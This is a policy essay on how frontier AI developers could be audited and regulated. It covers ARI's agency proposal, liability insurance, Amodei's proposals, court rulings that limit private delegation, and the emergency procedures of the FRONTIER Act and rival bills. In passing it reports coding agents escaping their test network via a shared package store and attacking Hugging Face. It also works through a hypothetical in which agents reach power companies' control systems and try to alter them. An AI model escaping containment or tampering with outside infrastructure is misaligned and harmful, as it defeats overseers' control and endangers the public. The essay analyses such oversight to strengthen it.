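A public agency can hold every power from access to suspension, and voters can at least remove the politicians who control it. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined 19 other organizations and five individuals in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked that any federal law let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, but did not say whether officials or private firms should carry them out.

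ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes government oversight of companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would examine these companies from the start, with one team testing their models and another inspecting their safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Only the government could impose penalties or decide whether a company's safety framework was adequate.

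ARI would admit private auditors later, and only to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Once they were admitted, each company would at first be checked by the government and one auditor of its choice for each kind of risk. If enough good auditors emerged, the company would choose one and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. This is a practical response to Scholl's objection, because a lenient auditor would risk being contradicted by one its client had not chosen, though it wouldn't help if both auditors missed the same fault.

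Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Because there are so few developers, that share would have to be fairly large. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Whether a government can hire the people and keep politics out

An agency would have to compete with developers for staff. ARI proposes giving the agency special authority over hiring and pay, perhaps by putting it inside a national laboratory. ARI expects the eventual shortage to be "one of volume, not competence", meaning that a government can employ enough experts to judge difficult cases but perhaps not enough to examine every model continuously.

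The UK AI Security Institute's record supports the first half of that claim. The institute has offered researchers up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for a leading AI company. It still recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra were technically serious.

But the Institute has never had to enforce anything. Some of its researchers may have joined to study the best models with the developers' cooperation, and might not want to defend orders in court. An enforcement agency would also need investigators and lawyers, though a government can find these much more easily than testers. The British example shows that a state can hire good testers at below-market pay, which is a large part of what critics doubt.

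Private experts would not necessarily be faster than officials, as the European standards show. An agency that must consult the public before changing a rule will also be slow, so ARI would add an emergency order that expires after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order would help with an obvious danger but do little about a standard that has gradually fallen out of date, a problem ARI leaves to regular reviews.

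Political change is a harder problem for a public agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Congress could make such a duty more durable by statute, but a president who disliked the agency could still appoint people who wouldn't use its powers, much as the SEC has changed the leadership of the PCAOB.

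An agency could also use its powers too freely, to reward friends or punish critics. Supporters of a statute can reply that this risk already exists. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. Masnick (2026), in *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad*, attacks the White House for keeping its review framework secret. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would give developers more protection than they have now. A determined president might still ignore the law, but a court would have published criteria to enforce.

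### Compulsory insurance

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a different solution to developers choosing their own auditors. The law would require developers to buy liability insurance. An auditor that misses a fault may lose its reputation, but an insurer also has to pay the claims, so it has a direct reason to inspect carefully. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover it would have the same effect as withholding a compulsory certificate.

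In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion took a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage for a gain of $2 billion, because its own expected loss was only $1 billion. Suppose the law requires $150 billion of cover on top of what the company can pay itself. An insurer that charges the expected payout would set the premium at $1.5 billion. The developer's expected cost rises to $2.5 billion, so it no longer takes the risk. In this example, any cover above $100 billion is enough, even though the possible damage is ten times that.

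Such cover would be hard to find. Aon, an insurance broker, put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024. Cover of $150 billion for one developer would take up about a fifth of that, and reinsurers also need the same capital to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers also have no record of past claims from which to set a price. If estimates of the chance of disaster range from 0.01% to 1%, the fair premium is anywhere from $15 million to $1.5 billion.

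Insurers have already been somewhat reluctant to cover much smaller AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

An insurer can gamble in the same way as a developer. One with $20 billion of capital that sells $150 billion of cover would collect premiums each year until a large loss bankrupted it. Insurance regulators would have to require it to hold enough capital or share the risk, so this plan too depends on a competent public authority.

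Nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a second layer, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. A shared layer for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how safely its rivals operate. But a cap on liability would again leave developers paying for only part of the damage they risk.

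Insurance is therefore better suited to harms in the hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars, such as a serious cyberattack, than to the worst catastrophes. It could still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly if the same weak controls lead to both kinds of harm. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a badly isolated test environment because it fears an attack on another company, but better isolation would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape.

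### What the developers want

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a pace of development that safety work can match.

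Amodei would let either government agencies or licensed third parties carry out the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The law could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company that followed all the rules would remain liable for harm, without the protection that Fathom offers. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws.

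ARI notes that OpenAI and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation. Common Dreams considers Amodei's proposal more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Some people take a developer's support as a reason to distrust a plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company can gain from a costly rule if the cost takes a larger share of its rivals' revenue. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. A plan that exempts smaller companies, as ARI's does, largely removes this advantage.

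Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. This would affect the company with the most powerful model first, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days before using a new model to develop the next. That may be a reasonable start while competitors do nothing similar, but it is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

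Amodei's critics think Anthropic's lobbying is more revealing than his essays. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, a draft from October, included none of them. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people in Congress treat a circulated draft as a statement of what a company is asking for.

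Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so developers could carry on as before with an official "stamp of approval". A public agency would face this problem as much as a private auditor would, and it would be just as serious if every developer were sincere.

A developer's support for a plan is weak evidence about whether the plan would work. It does suggest that the developer expects to be able to operate under the plan, which weakens the claim that such rules would destroy the industry. Support for regulation in general reveals less than support for a specific clause that would burden the company more than its rivals. Bullock proposes turning Amodei's essay into a strong federal bill and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. Democrats take control of both chambers of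 Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so the company may soon have to take a position.

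## Legal limits on giving private bodies coercive power

Courts in the United States and the European Union restrict private delegation, the transfer of government power to a person or organization outside the government. A legislature therefore can't empower private auditors to fine or stop AI developers simply by passing a law that says so. In the United States, a private body may help an agency do its work, but the agency must make the final decisions.

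### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

A 1935 federal law let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that would also bind smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private businesses were regulating their competitors. Congress rewrote the law, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld a version in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

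*The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives two constitutional grounds for the rule. One is the division of federal power among Congress, the president and the courts. The other is the Due Process Clause, which stops the government from taking people's liberty or property by unfair means. Due process could be a problem for the self-regulatory organization that Jay Clayton might let AI companies form. If employees of OpenAI and Google could block a smaller rival's model, the rival would have much the same complaint as the small coal producers.

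The Supreme Court considered the subject again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service, and a private non-profit estimates how much the fund needs. The Federal Communications Commission appoints the non-profit's board, can revise its estimates and sets the final charge. Challengers complained that the Commission rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court found it sufficient that the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

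The federal separation of powers does not bind states that pass AI laws. But states must respect due process, and some state constitutions add their own limits. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for the cost of killing boll weevils.

### FINRA's power to expel a broker

In 2022 a panel at FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, ordered Alpine Securities expelled for charging unauthorized fees and misusing customers' money. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, the regulator accused it of continuing to break the rules and began a fast-track case to expel it. That expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

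In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or Alpine had let the deadline for seeking review pass. A broker that can't trade may go out of business before the SEC reaches its case, so a later ruling in its favour would be worth little. In this preliminary ruling, the court found only that Alpine would probably win on this point, and it let FINRA's proceedings continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

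FINRA's fines are easier to defend, because a broker that appeals to the SEC usually need not pay until the SEC decides.

### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private non-profit that polices doping and track safety in American thoroughbred racing under a 2020 federal law. It proposes rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigates violations, imposes fines and bans, and can sue.

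In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the Authority because the FTC could not question the Authority's policy choices. The FTC had told people who objected to a rule on horseshoes that it could not overrule the Authority. Congress then let the FTC change any of the Authority's rules, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that this solved the problem with rulemaking.

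The dispute then moved to the Authority's enforcement powers, which the Fifth Circuit held unconstitutional in 2024. That October the Supreme Court let the Authority keep enforcing its rules while the case continued. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective*, the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment on 30 June 2025 and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. It did the same with rulings from the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, which had upheld the law.

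The appeals courts then disagreed again. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio among other states, upheld the law in December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. The Fifth Circuit again rejected the enforcement powers on 11 June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, in an opinion by Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*.

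Both sides have petitioned the Supreme Court. The Trump administration, which defends the Authority, urged the Court in August to hear the Fifth Circuit case and put the other on hold (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions were still pending on 8 September.

The two courts disagree about when enforcement happens. Duncan thinks it starts with the first subpoena or search, and the FTC has no say in those. He compares this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. The police can cancel a fine afterwards, but the enthusiasts are still enforcing the law. If an accused person settles, no official reviews the case. The Authority can also go to court for an injunction without asking the FTC.

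The Sixth Circuit put more weight on the FTC's power over the whole process. The FTC can review any penalty from scratch, and it could adopt a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before every case. Sauer and colleagues give the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and reach its own decision, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. The challengers also had to show that the law was invalid in all circumstances, which is difficult.

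FTC judges have rarely reviewed the Authority's penalties. Texas told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the Authority had made more than 2,000 track-safety rulings and taken more than 375 doping actions, while an FTC judge had reviewed penalties in only 13 cases (SCOTUSblog). That is about one review for every 180 rulings and actions, though many penalties may have been too small to be worth appealing.

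The video example would not apply well to AI. An agency can replay a race in two minutes, but repeating a test of a frontier model may take weeks and need experts the agency doesn't have. Even if the agency eventually sided with the developer, it could not restore the lead the developer had lost in the meantime. A federal law on AI auditors would also come before the stricter court early, because SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could sue there.

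### Who can appoint and dismiss the auditor

Congress could try to avoid the private delegation rule by making the auditor part of the government, but other limits would then apply. People who hold significant federal power in a continuing post are officers under the Constitution, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. Even if the statute calls the body private, courts look at whether the government created it for public purposes and kept permanent control of most board appointments to decide whether it is part of the government.

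The Fifth Circuit found that the horseracing Authority was private under this test and that its directors were therefore not officers. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the directors' status should depend instead on whether they exercise federal power, because otherwise Congress could escape the rules on appointments by giving that power to a corporation.

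The president must also be able to control officers. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that oversees financial auditors, which the parties agreed was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president needed a good reason to dismiss the SEC's commissioners. The Court held that these two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It let the board keep its powers but allowed the SEC to dismiss members at will.

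The remaining layer of protection from presidential control is now largely gone too. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025 without accusing her of misconduct, and she sued. According to the law firm MoloLamken, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the precedent that had let Congress shield agencies like the FTC from presidential control, but made an exception for the Federal Reserve. An AI agency probably couldn't use that exception, because the Court had traced the Federal Reserve's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States in an earlier order.

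An American auditor would therefore struggle to be fairly independent of the president while also holding final coercive power. A private body can choose its own directors, but an agency must be able to overrule it. If the auditor is instead a federal agency, it can make the final decision, but the president can dismiss its leaders. Developers and the public would then have little protection against a president who wants to misuse the agency, apart from the courts and whatever limits Congress writes into the statute.

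### Fines and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted how federal agencies impose fines. The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held that he had a right to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud under judge-made common law.

*Jarkesy* did not overrule a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules without a jury. A fine for failing to hire an AI auditor looks more like the workplace case, since the common law had no such duty, while a fine for lying about a model's safety looks more like *Jarkesy*. The Fifth Circuit has since gone further. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, it held in March 2026 that the FTC could not decide deceptive advertising claims in its own hearings. Pacific Legal Foundation,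 which represents some of the challengers in the horseracing litigation, argues that those fined by the Authority also have a right to a jury.

An agency can avoid most of this by suing in an ordinary court. The Attorneys General of California, New York and Illinois already have to do so for their main penalties, and the federal jury right doesn't bind the states. Suing is slower, though, since a federal civil case can take years to reach a jury.

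*Jarkesy* concerns fines and does not generally apply to orders to stop doing something. An agency might therefore be able to suspend a model without a jury but need one to fine the developer, even though the suspension could cost the developer far more. The developer would still be entitled to fair notice and a hearing, though in an emergency the hearing might come after the suspension.

### Making a company publish its own bad report

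The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has given states some room to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Laws that compel businesses to express opinions are harder to justify. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

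A law could probably make a developer publish how many times a model broke out of its test environment, but making the developer declare its own safeguards inadequate would be legally riskier, because that is a judgment it may sincerely reject. The Illinois audit law falls in between, since the developer must publish the auditor's conclusions but can presumably add that it disagrees. The New York bill largely avoids the problem by having the verifier publish the summary. Trade secrets would still need protection, because the government may have to compensate a company whose secrets it discloses.

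### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

The European counterpart comes from a 1958 ruling by the European Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a levy on scrap metal, and an Italian steelmaker called Meroni challenged its bill. The court ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could supervise strictly. It could not delegate wide discretion over policy, because this would shift responsibility to people not designated in the treaty.

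The Court loosened the rule in 2014. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) when it threatened financial stability. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the regulation specified when ESMA could act, whom it had to consult and how often it had to review a ban, and courts could check its decisions.

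ESMA is a public body that EU legislators created, so the judgment supports giving enforcement powers to a future European AI agency much more than to a private auditor. The AI Act takes the legally safer course of leaving every restriction to the Commission.

### Four designs for an AI auditor

No court appears to have ruled on any of these designs for AI, so the conclusions in this table are inferred from cases about coal, brokers, horse racing and scrap metal.

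| What the private auditor can do | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Refer a suspected breach to an agency | Safe | Safe |
| Withhold a certificate that a developer needs before release | Doubtful, but defensible if an agency can quickly overrule a refusal | Probably lawful under detailed rules and public supervision |
| Fine a developer, subject to agency review | Doubtful, and probably unlawful in the Fifth Circuit if the fine takes effect first | Doubtful |
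| Suspend a model on its own authority | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

An auditor that refers a breach to the agency compels nobody, because the agency makes every decision. This arrangement is most open to legal challenge over access to records, since the Fifth Circuit treats issuing a subpoena as government power. A careful law would therefore have the agency demand the files on the auditor's behalf.

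Compulsory certificates are harder to judge, because an auditor's refusal blocks the release before any official has looked at it. The Fifth Circuit itself upheld a similar arrangement in *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), where private actuaries had to certify the rates states paid to Medicaid insurers, using standards written by a private board. The federal health department had the final say on the rates, but three Supreme Court justices later expressed concern about letting a private group set the standards. An AI law would be legally safer if the agency adopted the standard itself, licensed several auditors and decided appeals within days. A similar system for AI is fairly plausible in Europe, where notified bodies already certify pacemakers under public supervision.

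A law that lets an auditor fine developers could be rewritten so that the auditor only proposes fines, which would not be due until the agency approved them. That should satisfy both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits. The agency might then have to try the case before a jury, at least if the charge resembled fraud. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could fine their clients, would probably need this change. Fathom's voluntary scheme is less open to legal challenge, because a developer can agree by contract to pay penalties and is free to leave. FINRA can't rely much on its members' consent, since brokers generally have to join.

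Letting a private auditor suspend a model would have the same defect that the court found in Alpine's expulsion. In the earlier example, a 45-day stop cost a developer up to $6.2 billion. If the agency took 60 days to review the stop, it would end before anyone in government had approved it. A legislature could instead have the auditor call an official, who would sign or refuse an emergency order the same day. *Consumers' Research* suggests that this approval might satisfy the rule on private delegation even if the official always said yes, but a developer would then have little protection against a mistaken auditor.

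## How an audit finding would become an order under the bills before Congress

The main federal bills on frontier AI leave the decision to stop a model to an official or a judge, which is legally safer. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) sets out the steps in the most detail. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

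Trahan has since rewritten the bill. The July text would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that her 19 November version would let states keep laws that are more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The thresholds, penalties and deadlines below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

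### Who must hire an IVO, and who licenses it

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules and license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess the biggest developers. A company's duties depend on its size:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
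- A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, much as Illinois will require.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in those 36 months. It must also hire an IVO to judge, on a continuing basis, whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

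Alphabet takes in $5 billion in less than a week, so for the biggest companies the spending test matters more. But a company needs an IVO only if it meets both tests, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would not need one, though its models could be as dangerous as any other company's. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law might also not cover a later company that builds equally capable models cheaply.

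To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that sets out the tests it will use, how it will recommend corrective action and check that the developer takes it, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

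Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $10 billion of expected benefits and a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $5 billion. Many people would reject that gamble. Unless the Under Secretary's rules settle the matter first, a private IVO would decide how much risk the public should bear.

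The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that submits a misleading plan, departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it can show that it found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a reason to report faults and recommend strict remedies, because a written warning protects its licence whether or not the developer acts on it. Losing the licence is also the main penalty an IVO faces, since the bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But IVOs still have some incentive to be lenient, because each developer chooses which licensed IVO to use.

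An IVO can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems on request. The developer may impose only narrow confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and business information, and the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see. A developer that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If it hid a fault for a month by keeping the IVO out, it would pay up to about $30 million, far less than the roughly $170 million that a month's delay cost in the earlier example. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to open its files, which makes refusing access riskier than the fine alone would.

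The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Developers then have a year from the date the first licence is granted to an IVO that has room for a client. The bill sets no such delay for the government's emergency powers.

### What happens if the developer rejects the advice

Suppose the July text is law in 2029. An IVO finds that a very large developer's internal coding agents can get out of their test network through a shared package store, as OpenAI's did in 2026. It recommends giving each agent its own store and keeping the agents offline until that work is done, which would take a month. The board decides to leave the agents running and add some monitoring instead.

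The ordinary cycle would run as follows:

1. On 5 March the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the company has no chance to soften it first. The IVO decides how often to report but must do so at least every six months.
2. By 19 March, 14 days later, the developer gives the IVO a written description of what it has done or intends to do.
3. By 26 March, seven days after the reply, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Here it says they are not.
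4. By 4 April the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings. By the same day it must publish a summary of the IVO's report and a redacted copy.

The public would learn about the fault from the published report, but the bill does not require the developer to publish its reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. Readers might reasonably assume that someone was fixing the fault.

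The board probably broke no law by rejecting the advice. The penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it, obtain an extra assessment when the Under Secretary demands one, or publish required information. They don't apply to a developer that fails to carry out a recommendation. The developer's reply must describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take", and a court would probably accept "none".

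A refusal could still be illegal if the company's framework promised a separate package store for each agent, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. Leaving the shared store in place would then expose the company to penalties of $1 million a day and a court order. The company could avoid that risk by promising less. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks and might try to use them to make companies promise to follow an IVO's advice, but the bill does not clearly authorize this.

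Another clause requires the Under Secretary to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". It appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may mean only that an IVO must correct its own work. Even if it applies to developers, the list of penalties for breaking the IVO rules does not mention it.

The penalties do cover a material misrepresentation in what the developer sends the Under Secretary. A company that promised to separate the stores but never intended to could therefore owe $1 million a day, while one that openly refused would owe nothing. Penalizing dishonesty is sensible, but this rule makes open refusal safer for a company that doesn't want to act.

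The FRONTIER Act would therefore improve on the White House Accord mainly because the government would learn of the disagreement. The accord leaves the final decision to the board, while the bill gives an official the IVO's report from the first day and the power to order another assessment, but not an ordinary correction. Supporters can defend that limit on the grounds that an IVO may be wrong and that a law requiring companies to obey a private body would invite a constitutional challenge. Congress could avoid that difficulty by letting the Under Secretary review a recommendation and adopt it as an order. The July text includes no such step between the IVO's advice and emergency powers.

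The bill gives the Under Secretary earlier warning of incidents than California's law gives state officials. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI recognized on 20 July 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably its own, so under this rule it would probably have had to report the attack by 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed it.

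### An emergency, day by day

Suppose the IVO keeps testing. On 2 April it finds that the agents can reach the control systems of outside power companies and sometimes try to change them. The IVO concludes that this is an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the government makes every later decision about the model.

| Date in 2029 | What happens | Who decides |
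|---|---|---|
| 2 April | The IVO concludes that the risk is imminent | IVO |
| 5 April | Deadline for the referral | IVO, which has no choice |
| 9 April (day 0) | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once | Commerce Secretary |
| 19 April (day 10) | Last day to request an expedited hearing | Developer |
| 19 May (day 40) | Deadline for a decision if the developer asked on day 10 | Commerce Secretary |
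| 21 May (day 42) | A final order replaces the provisional one, and the developer can go to court | Commerce Secretary |
| 24 May (day 45) | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order | Nobody, because it is automatic |
| 19 August | The final order lapses after 90 days unless renewed | Commerce Secretary |

The four days between the referral and the order are invented. The bill requires the IVO to refer the matter, but it neither requires the Secretary to act on the referral nor sets a deadline for considering it. A Secretary who did not want to upset the company could ignore the referral. The Secretary can also issue an order without a referral, and can issue one to any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO.

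Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and let it respond or fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing. An order can cover all use of a model or only part of it. In this case, the Secretary could ban the agents from running with an internet connection. The order also applies to modified versions of the model, and to later models that the developer trains largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and changing its name.

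The Secretary may not need to show that a disaster is about to happen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk, as in California's law, only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the risk only has to exist now, even if the harm might be a year away. A bold Secretary could use this wording to turn a rejected recommendation into an emergency order, which would partly fill the gap in the ordinary procedure. A judge might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning.

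The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer can shorten the wait by asking early. If it asks on 10 April, the Secretary has until 10 May to decide, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision unless a final order replaces it. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the order lapses and the Secretary cannot issue another on essentially the same facts.

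Fixing the fault may be quicker than arguing about it. If the engineers separate the package stores by 12 April and the company asks the Secretary to lift the order, the Secretary must answer by 26 April. The Secretary must lift the order if the company has met the order's conditions.

No court can review the facts behind a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. Before then, a developer can bring only a constitutional claim. If the Secretary stopped the agents for 45 days and let the order lapse, no court could ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. A Secretary who expected to lose in court might therefore let an order lapse rather than make it final.

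The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a judgment, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. Either side can appeal within 30 days. Since a final order lasts 90 days, it could expire before the appeal ends, though the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after making a new finding for each renewal.

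The fine for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine. Its executives might worry more about the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for anyone who willfully breaks an order or directs others to.

The emergency procedure would also restrict the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer informally told to hold back a release for that reason could ask a court to block the instruction. Some developers might consider this the most valuable clause in the bill, given the claims that the Trump administration already stops releases under unpublished criteria.

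### The same case under the SAFE AI Act

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, would give the government more of the work. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compare the draft with two rival bills and judge it the strongest.

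A government evaluator, not an IVO, would therefore examine the coding agents, and might find the shared package store before anyone put the agents to work. Models would also have to meet government safety standards. If a standard required isolated test environments, the board's refusal to separate the stores would violate it. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This would supply the ordinary correction that the FRONTIER Act lacks, but only if a standard covers the fault.

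The Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the developer would be liable for unintended actions its models took against other people. Hashim and colleagues add that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and maintain a set level of human oversight. None of the other bills directly addresses the pace of development in this way.

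The main weakness is that most measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. A fault found in the first year could lead to an order only if it were serious enough to justify an emergency one. The sponsors' announcement promises developers "due process" but gives no timetable for hearings or appeals.

### The same case under the MONITOR Act

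The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on IVOs to examine the models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

Licensing shifts the burden of delay to the developer. If the developer wanted to sell the coding agents to customers and the IVO reported that the agents could escape, officials could withhold approval until the developer separated the stores. They would not have to prove an emergency by a certain date. However, a slow office could hold up a harmless model in the same way.

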